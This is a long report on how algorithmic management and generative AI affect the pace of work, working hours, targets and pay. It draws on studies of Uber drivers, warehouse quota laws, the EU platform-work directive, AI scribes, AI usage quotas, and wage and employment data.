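Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half. The mean share stayed at 25%, consistent with Uber's statement that its share, averaged over time, has been stable for many years. But Uber took a larger percentage of the fare on expensive trips, so the average across trips understates its share of total fares. For example, if Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%.

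Binns and colleagues found that the amount Uber kept per hour a driver spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 after the change. General inflation may explain part of the rise, and Uber has to cover its other costs from this money. Passengers also paid higher fares, so there is little sign that clients gained at drivers' expense.

Of 114 drivers with records throughout the two years around the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Pay also became harder to predict, at least for a while. A statistical model trained on 2022 trips could not predict 2023 pay at all, but one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern.

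Uber rejected the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop* (2025). The study has clear limits. Its sample was 258 volunteers out of about 100,000 drivers, and people with complaints were probably more likely to sign up. Drivers also said that Uber had recruited many new drivers, which would lengthen everyone's waits under any pricing system. Dynamic pricing directly causes the wide variation in Uber's share from trip to trip, but the data can't show how much of the fall in hourly pay it caused.

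Drivers lost out under dynamic pricing even though Uber didn't require them to complete more trips an hour. Their pay fell, their unpaid time increased, and many spent more of the day parked.

### How common these systems are

*Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025), an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, found that about 90% of firms in the United States used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The definition covers everything from software that draws up a rota to software that recommends a dismissal, so a firm can be counted without running anything like Amazon's warehouses. Most managers said the tools improved their decisions, but more than a quarter worried that the tools did not adequately protect workers' health.

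Workers report less algorithmic management, perhaps because they don't always know about it. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2024) presents Alexander Hertel-Fernandez's survey of 1,273 American workers. In it, 68% reported some form of electronic monitoring, and about four in ten said an automated system assigned their tasks or schedule.

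Of workers whose employer monitored their productivity all the time, 46% said they worked faster than was healthy or safe, compared with 15% of those who were never monitored in this way. The constantly monitored workers were also more likely to be anxious (53% against 41%) and to have been injured at work in the past year (9% against 4%). Adjusting for occupation, industry and other characteristics narrowed the injury gap only slightly, to 9.6% against 5.2%. But only 7% of the whole sample, roughly 90 people, had been injured, so the injury comparison rests on small numbers.

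The purpose of the monitoring seemed to matter a great deal. Hertel-Fernandez found no link between working too fast and monitoring that workers thought was meant to protect their safety or improve their performance. Among workers who strongly agreed that their employer monitored them to discipline people, 57% said they worked too fast, compared with 14% of those who strongly disagreed. People who already feel hurried may be more likely to see monitoring as disciplinary, so the survey can't establish which came first. The pattern does fit what call-centre agents reported about software used for coaching and for discipline.

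### Warehouse quota laws

California passed the first American law on warehouse quotas in 2021, and it took effect in January 2022. Large warehouse employers must give each worker a written description of any quota and the consequences of missing it. They may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers can also ask for their own speed records, which helps them show that a quota was impossible to meet lawfully.

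By December 2024, four states had laws requiring employers to disclose quotas, according to the Senate HELP Committee. Senator Edward Markey and other senators introduced a federal bill in May 2024 and a bipartisan version in September (Senator Markey's office, 2024). Neither passed before that Congress ended.

These laws protect a worker's breaks but do not limit the pace of work between them. If each item takes 12 seconds, a quota of 300 an hour leaves no time to use the toilet, so it would probably be unlawful. Allowing five minutes an hour would lower the quota to 275. If a new machine cut the time to eight seconds an item, the employer could raise the quota to 412 and still allow five minutes, taking all the time the machine saved.

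Enforcement depends partly on what counts as a quota. In June 2024, California fined Amazon nearly $6 million, alleging that it had failed to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon again said it did not have fixed quotas. If the law did not cover standards that move with a team's performance, employers could avoid it by ranking workers against each other.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

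The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers the about 43 million people in the EU who find work through platforms, but not British Uber drivers or ordinary employees of warehouse companies.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes the main changes under the EU's new directive on gig work. The law will presume that a person is an employee if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Employee status can bring a minimum wage and sick pay. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them and consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. Only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels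 Times, 2026) adds that workers can contest decisions affecting their conditions.

Mistaken suspensions are a serious problem when software decides whom to suspend. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared. A human reviewer could catch such errors, but only with the time and authority to overrule the software.

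The directive also forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on platform workers or endanger their health. This rule comes closer to regulating pace than the American quota laws do, but national authorities and courts will have to decide what "undue" means. The directive does not cap a platform's share of the fare, so a platform could explain its pricing system, consult drivers about it and keep taking 40% of the fare on expensive trips.

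Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive in place. The Czech government expects the main provisions of its law to apply from January 2027 (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). France has said it will be late. According to Eurofound (2026), Germany had not published a draft by late September and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work. Unions fear that some governments will use the directive's implementation to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026).

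A directive binds governments, so a driver in a country that has missed the deadline generally can't rely on it against a private company. The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a different directive.

Regulators and courts have meanwhile acted under older laws. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that gave riders worse access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

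## Generative AI and the pace and length of the working day

Companies use warehouse scanners and driving apps to control work that is easy to count. Generative AI, software that writes text, code or other material on request, has spread mostly among desk workers, much of whose work is hard to count, so employers can't always capture the time it saves by raising a target. Customer support is an exception, because employers there already timed every conversation. The first large study of generative AI in a real workplace was also done in customer support.

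### Support agents with an AI assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines and served small businesses in the United States. The company gave some of them an assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, mainly from autumn 2020. It read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The assistant's vendor had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

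Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and could hold only a few each week, so agents got the tool at different times. This let the researchers compare agents who had it with colleagues who did not have it yet or never got it.

| Measure | Average before | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | Up 0.30, or 15% |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | Down 3.7 minutes |
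| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | Up 0.37, or 15% |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | Up 1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | No meaningful change |

Shorter chats explain only part of the extra output. Cutting a chat from 43 minutes to 39.3 lets an agent handle about 9% more chats in the same time, but agents handled 15% more. They made up the rest by running more chats at once, about 1.8 on average instead of 1.7. So some of the gain came from agents dividing their attention further, although a good tool may make a second conversation easier to follow.

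The job seems to have improved in other ways. Customers wrote in a friendlier tone, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. Among agents with less than six months' experience, the share who left fell by 10 percentage points from a baseline of 25%. This last result is less certain than the others, because the company may have given the tool first to agents it expected to stay.

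With the AI assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Yet the most skilled agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over the months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these agents may have found it less tiring to accept an adequate reply than to write a better one. If so, some of them benefited from the assistant through easier work.

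Agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no pay records and do not report what happened to the targets after the tool was introduced. Managers told them that the tool had probably raised bonuses, but also that firms commonly adjust a target when too many agents reach it. The researchers therefore mention a possible ratchet effect, in which higher output leads to higher targets. A higher target for everyone would be hardest on agents the tool had not helped, including some whose chats had trained it. The researchers also calculate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work.

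The agents did keep part of the gain, as a skill that other employers would pay for. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. These estimates are noisy because breakdowns were rare.

### A technology firm where nobody ordered more work

In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Ranganathan and Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, report that employees with access to AI at an American technology company worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day. The company, which had about 200 employees, paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. The researchers studied it for eight months of 2025, watching people at work two days a week, following internal messages and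 holding more than 40 long interviews.

Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. People prompted the AI during lunch or in meetings, and some sent a last prompt before leaving their desks so that it could work while they were away. Some ran several AI agents at once, or returned to projects they had long put off. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

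This is work intensification, since people did more in each hour and had fewer pauses. Management set no target, and most of the extra work began as something people wanted to try, so this case doesn't fit the claim that employers raise targets.

Still, the work was more voluntary for some employees than for others. A product manager who wrote code with AI chose to do so, but the engineers who had to check and finish that code had much less choice. Expectations of speed also rose as people saw how much their colleagues were getting done, which made it harder for anyone to do less. In Taylor's workshops, by contrast, workers put pressure on anyone who produced too much. Employees also absorbed work that might once have justified hiring someone, so the company gained without asking them to do more.

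Ranganathan and Ye describe one firm in an industry that is unusually keen on AI. They had no similar firm without the tools to compare it with, and the article gives no measurements of hours. Their evidence is useful for understanding how extra work can build up, but much weaker on how often it does.

Figures from monitoring software suggest that the pattern may be wider, but they are hard to interpret. Futurism's *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever* cites data from ActivTrak, which tracks computer use at work, showing that the average time spent in AI tools rose eightfold in two years. Fortune (2026) reported that time spent on email had doubled while focused work fell. The rise in AI use could mean that people are doing more work, or that they have moved the same work into AI tools.

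### Employers that expect more

Published cases of an employer raising a numerical output target because of generative AI are rare. None yet includes both the old and new figures, which are on record for the cheque-proofing standards of the 1980s. The evidence is mostly surveys and statements by executives.

The chief executive of Incedo, a data and AI company, told Business Insider in January 2026 that coding assistants had raised workers' productivity by 25% to 40%. He said that companies across the technology industry were under pressure to produce more, cut staff or both, and that Incedo had reduced its own workforce because of AI. As in the claims office, such cuts can increase the workload of the remaining staff even if nobody mentions a target.

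A February 2026 survey by ResumeTemplates, a website for job seekers, covered 1,250 full-time American office workers. According to In Business Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence, Workload, and Productivity Expectations*, 21% said their employer required them to use AI and another 39% said their employer expected it. Allwork.Space's *31% of Workers Say AI Added Tasks Instead of Saving Time* (2026) reports that about a third had heavier workloads as employers raised their expectations, but most respondents did not say that AI had added to their work. The survey is weak evidence because it was an online poll by a company with an interest in marketing itself.

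The longest reported hours are at the companies that build the tools. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described weeks-long development pushes that took more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). These employees presumably have some of the best AI assistance available, but they still worked long hours. The race between these companies to release products is probably a bigger cause of the hours than the tools are.

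### Doctors and AI scribes

An AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the note for the medical record. The clinician then corrects and signs it. Hospitals buy scribes largely because doctors spend so much time on records, often in the evening, and this work contributes to burnout.

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), compared 1,809 clinicians who got an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, those with a scribe spent 16 minutes less on notes and 13 minutes less on the electronic health record as a whole. A few of the saved minutes may have gone into other record work, such as answering patients' messages. Clinicians with a scribe also saw about half a patient more per week. Their record work outside scheduled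 hours fell by three minutes, too little to distinguish from no change.

These savings are small. Before they had scribes, primary-care clinicians spent about an hour on patient records for every hour of clinical care, according to NEJM Clinician. The average saving across all specialties was about two minutes per hour.

The extra half-visit probably used up most of the time saved. Clinicians with scribes had been seeing about 28 patients a week. If a visit takes 30 minutes, that is 14 scheduled hours, in which a scribe saves about 23 minutes of record time. Half a visit adds 15 minutes with the patient and up to 13 minutes of record work, because these clinicians spent nearly seven hours on the record for every eight hours of appointments. The added time is between 15 and 28 minutes, depending on how much of the record work happens during the visit. The comparison holds for other visit lengths,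 since the time saved and the time added would change in the same proportion.

None of the five hospitals required clinicians with scribes to book more patients, so the hospitals did not take the time back through a higher target. Before statistical adjustment, weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among clinicians with scribes and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others. The extra half-visit therefore reflects a smaller fall among clinicians with scribes, who may have filled free slots when they had the energy.

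Some clinicians benefited much more than the average. The third of clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on notes and saw one more patient a week. Women cut their record work outside scheduled hours by six minutes, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants cut theirs by 20. At four of the five health systems, clinicians had chosen to use a scribe, so the sample probably overrepresented people who expected to gain from one.

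*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) looked more closely at 310 physicians at one of these systems, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The time they spent on records outside working hours fell from 20.0 to 17.4 minutes per scheduled hour, though the study had no comparison group. In a survey, 86.5% said the scribe had reduced the time they spent on notes. But the physicians who believed they had saved the most time had not reliably saved more than the others. The relief physicians feel may come partly from not having to remember a conversation until they have time to write it up.

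Earlier studies found large falls in burnout among clinicians who used AI scribes. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the five-system study, thinks the minutes saved are unlikely to fully explain those falls, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*.

If so, an AI scribe can make a doctor's day easier while freeing almost no time. UCSF gave clinicians the scribe without expecting higher output in return, but its researchers note that a hospital makes a financial return on a scribe only if clinicians bill for more work, and that asking them to see more patients could cancel the gain in well-being. In the five-system study, the extra billing came to about $167 per clinician a month, so the vendor's fee may exceed that income at some hospitals.

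### Shorter hours in South Korea, longer hours in the United States

The best evidence that workers can keep the saved time comes from Suh and Oh's *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of 5,512 South Korean workers in May and June 2025. Workers reported how long their main tasks took with and without generative AI, and how much they produced compared with before. Those who had used it in the previous week had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them had saved almost nothing, while a small group had saved more than 20%.

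The time workers saved had effectively no correlation with the change in their output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job, doing the same work with less effort. Workers who saved time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output had not changed.

This resembles what the clerk in the piece-rate example did by hiding the gain, and it counts against the claim that efficiency tools always make people busier. Suh and Oh suggest it was possible because output quotas are often fixed or slow to change, but this is an inference, as they do not compare workers with and without quotas.

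The size of the leisure gain is also uncertain. The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour a week. That is well under half of the time they reported saving, and the rest may have gone into other tasks or an earlier finish. All the figures depend on people's own estimates, and 36% of users said their output had fallen, many of whom said they were not yet used to the tools.

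Workers may not keep their new free time. Suh and Oh, who work at South Korea's central bank, expect output to rise as people get better at using AI, and write that performance incentives and redesigned jobs will probably be needed for the full productivity benefit. An employer that followed this advice would be trying to turn that free time into output.

In the United States, by contrast, working time rose in occupations more exposed to AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used time diaries from 2004 to 2023, taken from an annual government survey in which thousands of people account for the previous day in 15-minute steps. They scored each occupation's exposure by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. The difference between an occupation a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking and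 one three-quarters of the way up was 3.75 hours of work a week. People in exposed occupations also had less leisure, particularly for socialising, relaxing and travelling.

That is a large effect for a product that was about a year old when the data ended. The diaries don't record who used AI, so another change in these occupations after the pandemic could be responsible. The sample also included some unemployed people, whom the researchers classified by their last occupation, so average hours could have risen partly because more people had jobs.

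Jiang and colleagues also looked at which workers' hours grew most, which is better evidence of who captures the gain. Hours rose more where a few employers dominated local hiring, so workers had worse outside options. They also rose more where firms competed hard for customers and had to pass much of the gain on to them. When the pandemic sent people home in 2020, hours grew more in jobs with greater exposure to AI monitoring. This suggests that AI can lengthen the working day by helping employers observe workers, even if it doesn't help with the work itself.

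The Korean and American results don't necessarily conflict. The Korean survey measured how much less time people needed for existing tasks, while the diaries measured the whole working day. A worker could save time on existing tasks and still work a longer day if new tasks more than filled the time saved, as they did at the technology firm that Ranganathan and Ye studied.

### A quota for using AI

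Some employers have set targets for how much people use AI instead of how much they produce. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of such a quota, because the researchers obtained the text of every question that employees at a large Chinese medical-device company asked its internal AI assistant.

The company opened the assistant to its roughly 5,000 non-production staff in March 2025. A salesperson preparing to visit a hospital could use it to put together a customer profile and sales pitch in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60. But by the end of the month, only 14.8% of staff had tried it. The chief executive's office then ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who fell short got a warning the first time, and repeat offenders were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

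The order got people to try the assistant, and 59.1% had used it at least once by the end of June. It also led many to pad their query counts. Among people who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. About 31% of queries either repeated one the same person had already made that month or were unrelated to work. Activity surged in the last days before each deadline.

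Branches complained that the quota took too much time, and in July headquarters halved it to 100 in an informal memo that only some branches treated as binding. Nineteen branches switched at once, others followed later, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under the two quotas in the same month.

Halving the quota cut usage by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up 90% of the decline, while the number of useful ones barely changed. Monthly sales rose by 7% among more than 500 sales staff, the only group with individual performance data.

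The sales result is less certain than the other findings. It comes from eight branches, and the margin of error runs from roughly 1% to 13%. It is also larger than the time saved would suggest. If a padded query takes two minutes, dropping 26 saves less than an hour a month, or around half a percent of working time. The timing may have mattered more, because the rush to meet the quota came at the end of the month and could have interrupted sales work.

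The 200-query quota is a clear example of the multitask problem. The company rewarded the number of queries because it couldn't easily reward good use of the tool. The quota also meant that an AI tool added to people's workload on management's orders, though the target was for usage, not output. Headquarters later lowered the target because employees objected, but it didn't first look at what they had been asking the tool, so it could not have known how much of the usage was padding.

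### Workers who hide their use of AI, or exaggerate it

Workers may also use AI less when someone is tracking how much they use it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for short jobs. They sorted images into categories for a fixed $10. After giving a first answer for each image, they saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. A personnel specialist then reviewed their results, and 30% of the freelancers would get a second job at double pay.

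The specialist saw how accurate each worker had been and, for a randomly chosen group, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers in that group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others. Because they followed the AI less, they were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%.

The workers held back from relying on the AI even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be with the same AI in the next job. Telling them that the specialist already knew of their good record made no difference. They worried most that relying on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. The worry was reasonable, because when some of the same workers later rated one another, they marked a person down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

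This concern about image differs from the fear of a higher target. A clerk who expects the target to rise uses the tool fully and hides the time it saves, so the clerk gains and the employer doesn't find out about it. Almog's freelancers, who had no target to protect, gave up some of the tool's help and did worse work, so nobody gained. A believable promise to leave targets alone would reassure the clerk but not the freelancers. Keeping usage records from the people who decide on promotions would help the freelancers, but the clerk would still have to worry about anyone who could see the output.

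The experiment used a tool that recommends answers, not generative AI. Attitudes to using AI also vary between workplaces, and where managers are enthusiastic about it, workers have a reason to exaggerate its benefits. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that employees have lied about how much AI has helped them, and feel pressure to use it even when it slows them down. A manager who believed them could raise targets to capture time savings that did not exist.

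## Where the money from generative AI has gone so far

An hour saved at work becomes money only when the deployer sells more, pays for less labour or changes its prices. Surveys of how people spend their working day can't show who gets that money, so economists have looked for it in official wage records, payrolls and company accounts. They have found little change in the average worker's pay, fewer jobs for young people in some occupations, and high profits that may have little to do with AI.

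### Twenty-nine cents of each extra dollar

The most direct estimate of workers' share comes from *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026). It relies on differences between states in an industry's mix of jobs, such as the mix of programmers and bid writers at oil companies in Texas and Oklahoma. Johnston and Makridis scored occupations by how much of the work AI could do or assist, then used each industry's pre-pandemic mix of jobs to calculate its exposure to AI in each state. They followed output, employment and wages from 2017 to 2024, removing the effects of anything that affected a whole state or a whole industry in a given year, such as a high oil price.

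In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Makridis and Johnston give the results for an industry with one standard deviation more exposure, a common statistical yardstick for a typical difference. By 2024, such an industry produced about 10% more than it otherwise would have, employed 3.9% more people and paid 4.8% more in total wages. Wages make up roughly 60% of output, so the workers' share of the extra output is

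$$\frac{0.60\times 4.8\%}{10\%}=0.288$$

or about 29 cents per dollar. For an industry that would otherwise have produced $100, the sum looks like this:

| | Without the extra exposure | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $100.00 | $110.00 | $10.00 |
| Wages | $60.00 | $62.88 | $2.88 |
| Everything else | $40.00 | $47.12 | $7.12 |
| Wages as a share of output | 60.0% | 57.2% | −2.8 points |

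The patent study of American firms also found 29 cents, but the match is a coincidence because the study measured workers' share of a firm's surplus rather than their share of its extra output.

Makridis and Johnston describe the other 71 cents as profit, but they infer this from the gap between output and wages. They adjust output for price changes, so if the more exposed industries cut their prices, some of that money stayed with customers.

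Most of the $2.88 that went to workers paid for additional employees. Employing 3.9% more people at the old rate of pay would cost $2.34, which leaves 54 cents for higher pay. Surplus accounting treats the wages of extra workers as the cost of an extra input, not as a share of the gain. The gain is then $10.00 minus $2.34, or $7.66, and the workers' 54 cents is about 7% of it. Their percentage would be somewhat higher if the industries also used more equipment, because the cost of that equipment would also be subtracted from the gain.

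The article says the labour share fell by five percentage points, but its other figures imply a fall of 2.8 points, from 60% to 57.2%. That is a relative fall of about 5%, so the article's figure is probably a percentage mislabelled as percentage points. The working paper's abstract mentions a fall in the labour share without giving its size.

The abstract also gives the rise in output as 7% instead of 10%, and doesn't specify a year. The 10% is for 2024, so the 7% may be an average over all the years since the effect began. Dividing the same wage growth by 7% would give workers 41 cents of each extra dollar, but that would be wrong if the two figures cover different periods. The 29 cents is therefore a rough number even if the method is sound.

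The gains also depended on the kind of work. Employment rose by about 4% where AI needed a person to work with it. Where AI could do tasks alone, employment did not change significantly and total wages fell slightly. The employment gains came almost entirely in states where workers had changed jobs often before the pandemic. In the other states, employment did not grow and pay rose less, as the theory of outside options would predict.

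### An effect that begins in 2021

Output in the more exposed industries began to pull ahead in 2021, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. Makridis and Johnston reply that businesses already had other tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, the marketing writer Jasper and Microsoft products built on GPT-3. The support agents studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond did have such a tool from autumn 2020. But Copilot was still in limited preview in 2021, and it is hard to believe that enough people were using generative AI to change the output of whole industries.

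AI's effect also looks too small to explain the rise in output per worker in these figures, which was about 6% (10% more output from 3.9% more people). *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adopting AI raises output per worker by 4% at European firms. It finds no job losses, and workers at the adopting firms earned more. In the United States, census data cited by Brookings show that fewer than a fifth of firms use AI in any capacity. If those firms are of average size and gain 4%, output per worker across an industry rises by only 0.8%. Large firms adopt AI more often, so the true figure is probably higher, but even if every firm adopted AI, the gain would be only 4%.

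Remote work could explain the early start. In 2021, the economy was recovering from the pandemic, and companies whose staff could work from home may have recovered faster. AI can also help with many of the jobs that people can do from home. Comparing the same industry across states removes the effect of a national boom in that industry, but not an advantage for Texas oil companies that happened to have more office staff. Brookings lists remote work and over-hiring during the pandemic among the reasons studies based on exposure remain inconclusive.

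Makridis later tested the result using reports of actual AI use, working with Highfill and Samuels, two economists from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, they found that output had grown faster since 2020 in the industries and states where more workers said in 2025–2026 that they used AI frequently. They call this a description, not evidence that AI caused the growth. Businesses that were already growing may have had more money to spend on AI. The pattern in output did not appear when they measured AI use by industry alone, from a survey of employers.

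The 29 cents therefore describes how American industries with many AI-exposed jobs divided their extra output after 2020, but it is much weaker evidence of how the gains from AI were divided.

### Danish chatbot users and their pay

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) avoids part of this problem by asking workers in Denmark whether they use AI. The study surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, drawn from 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, accounting, teaching and customer support. It linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared users with non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT.

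Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues, by about 9% where the employer encouraged chatbots and 4% where it didn't, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed. After November 2022, users' earnings and hours changed no differently from those of non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect above 2% in either direction. Even people who used a chatbot daily or said it saved them over an hour a day had no detectable gain in earnings. In all, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

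Even if the Danish workers' pay rose by no more than 2%, they could have received much of the productivity gain, because the average gain may also be small. If a chatbot saves someone 3% of their working time, passing on the whole saving would raise their pay by about 3%, so a 2% raise would give them two-thirds of the gain. An earlier version of the study, from 2025, estimated that only 3–7% of users' productivity gains reached them as higher earnings. The main text of the 2026 version no longer gives that figure, but it reports that users put the average effect on their earnings at between 0% and 0.5%, roughly a tenth of the percentage of working time they thought they had saved.

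Workers seem to have spent most of the saved time on more work. About 85% of Danish users said they spent it on other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. This contrasts with Suh and Oh's conclusion that Korean workers mostly took the gain as leisure, though Danish workers may have been reluctant to report resting.

Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. Reviewing AI output and checking that its use follows the rules made up 35% of the new AI-related work that people described. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of chatbots, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. If a tool saves one teacher an hour of preparation but gives another an extra hour of checking homework, there is no net gain for anyone to capture.

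Users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of Danish workers in general. But people often change occupation because the new one pays better, and Humlum and Vestergaard did not compare these users with non-users who had also moved. The chatbot may have helped them learn the new job, as the researchers suggest, without causing most of the raise. Too few users changed occupation to affect the average.

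The American and Danish results on pay are consistent. Makridis and Johnston found that one standard deviation of exposure raised hourly wages by only 1.0–1.1% in 2023–2024, which is within the Danish limit of 2%. The results differ mainly on job growth. The more exposed American industries hired more people, while Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots showed no difference in employment from other workplaces, to within 2%.

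The studies disagree partly because they count different things. The American data include new companies and people who move to them, which a comparison of existing Danish workplaces would miss. The American effect also began in 2021, while the Danish comparison starts from November 2022, so any changes between those dates are included in the American estimate of AI's effect but are part of the Danish baseline. Both studies end in 2024, before the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

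Makridis and Johnston also offer Danish wage-setting as an explanation, since collective agreements cover about 82% of workers in Denmark and about 12% in the United States. This is less convincing, because most people in the Danish study negotiate their pay with their employer every year, and software developers and marketing staff, whose pay is flexible, gained no more than teachers, whose pay is set centrally.

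The Danish study can't show whether employers kept the gain, because its records of company finances stop in 2022. Chatbots may have raised profits, or the time they saved may have produced little that anyone would pay for. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, surveyed firms in four countries and found that many used generative AI but saw little effect on employment or revenue per worker.

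### Fewer jobs for young workers

Average pay can stay flat while some people lose a great deal, because people a firm never hires don't appear in its wage records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studies hiring with monthly data from ADP, an American payroll company. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

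Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 they started with). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

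The shortfall came mainly from hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay did not adjust in the same way. The shortfall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do the task themselves. Dial telephones mostly hurt operators already in the job, whereas AI may be hurting those trying to get in.

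Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. The two groups of occupations had followed somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs.

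The Danish data allow a more direct test. Jobs for young workers in exposed occupations also declined there, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that AI adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment. This is strong evidence that firms' own use of chatbots isn't the main cause of the decline, but firms may also stop hiring in anticipation of AI or because they lose business to rivals that use it. The Danish data also end 18 months before ADP's.

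Other American studies disagree even when they use the same data. Dominski and Lee (2025) linked their own exposure scores to the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, and found that rising exposure was associated with higher unemployment, according to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025). Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) used the same survey and found that unemployment had risen less in more exposed occupations, as Brookings reports. Whatever AI's role, unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to the Stanford institute SIEPR.

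There is also some evidence that AI is holding down raises. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by the investment firm Apollo that compared pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use AI. After 2023, real wages in the most exposed occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less than in the least exposed ones, while employment did not change significantly. The lowest-paid quarter of workers had the largest shortfall, 10.7 points, and the highest-paid quarter had none.

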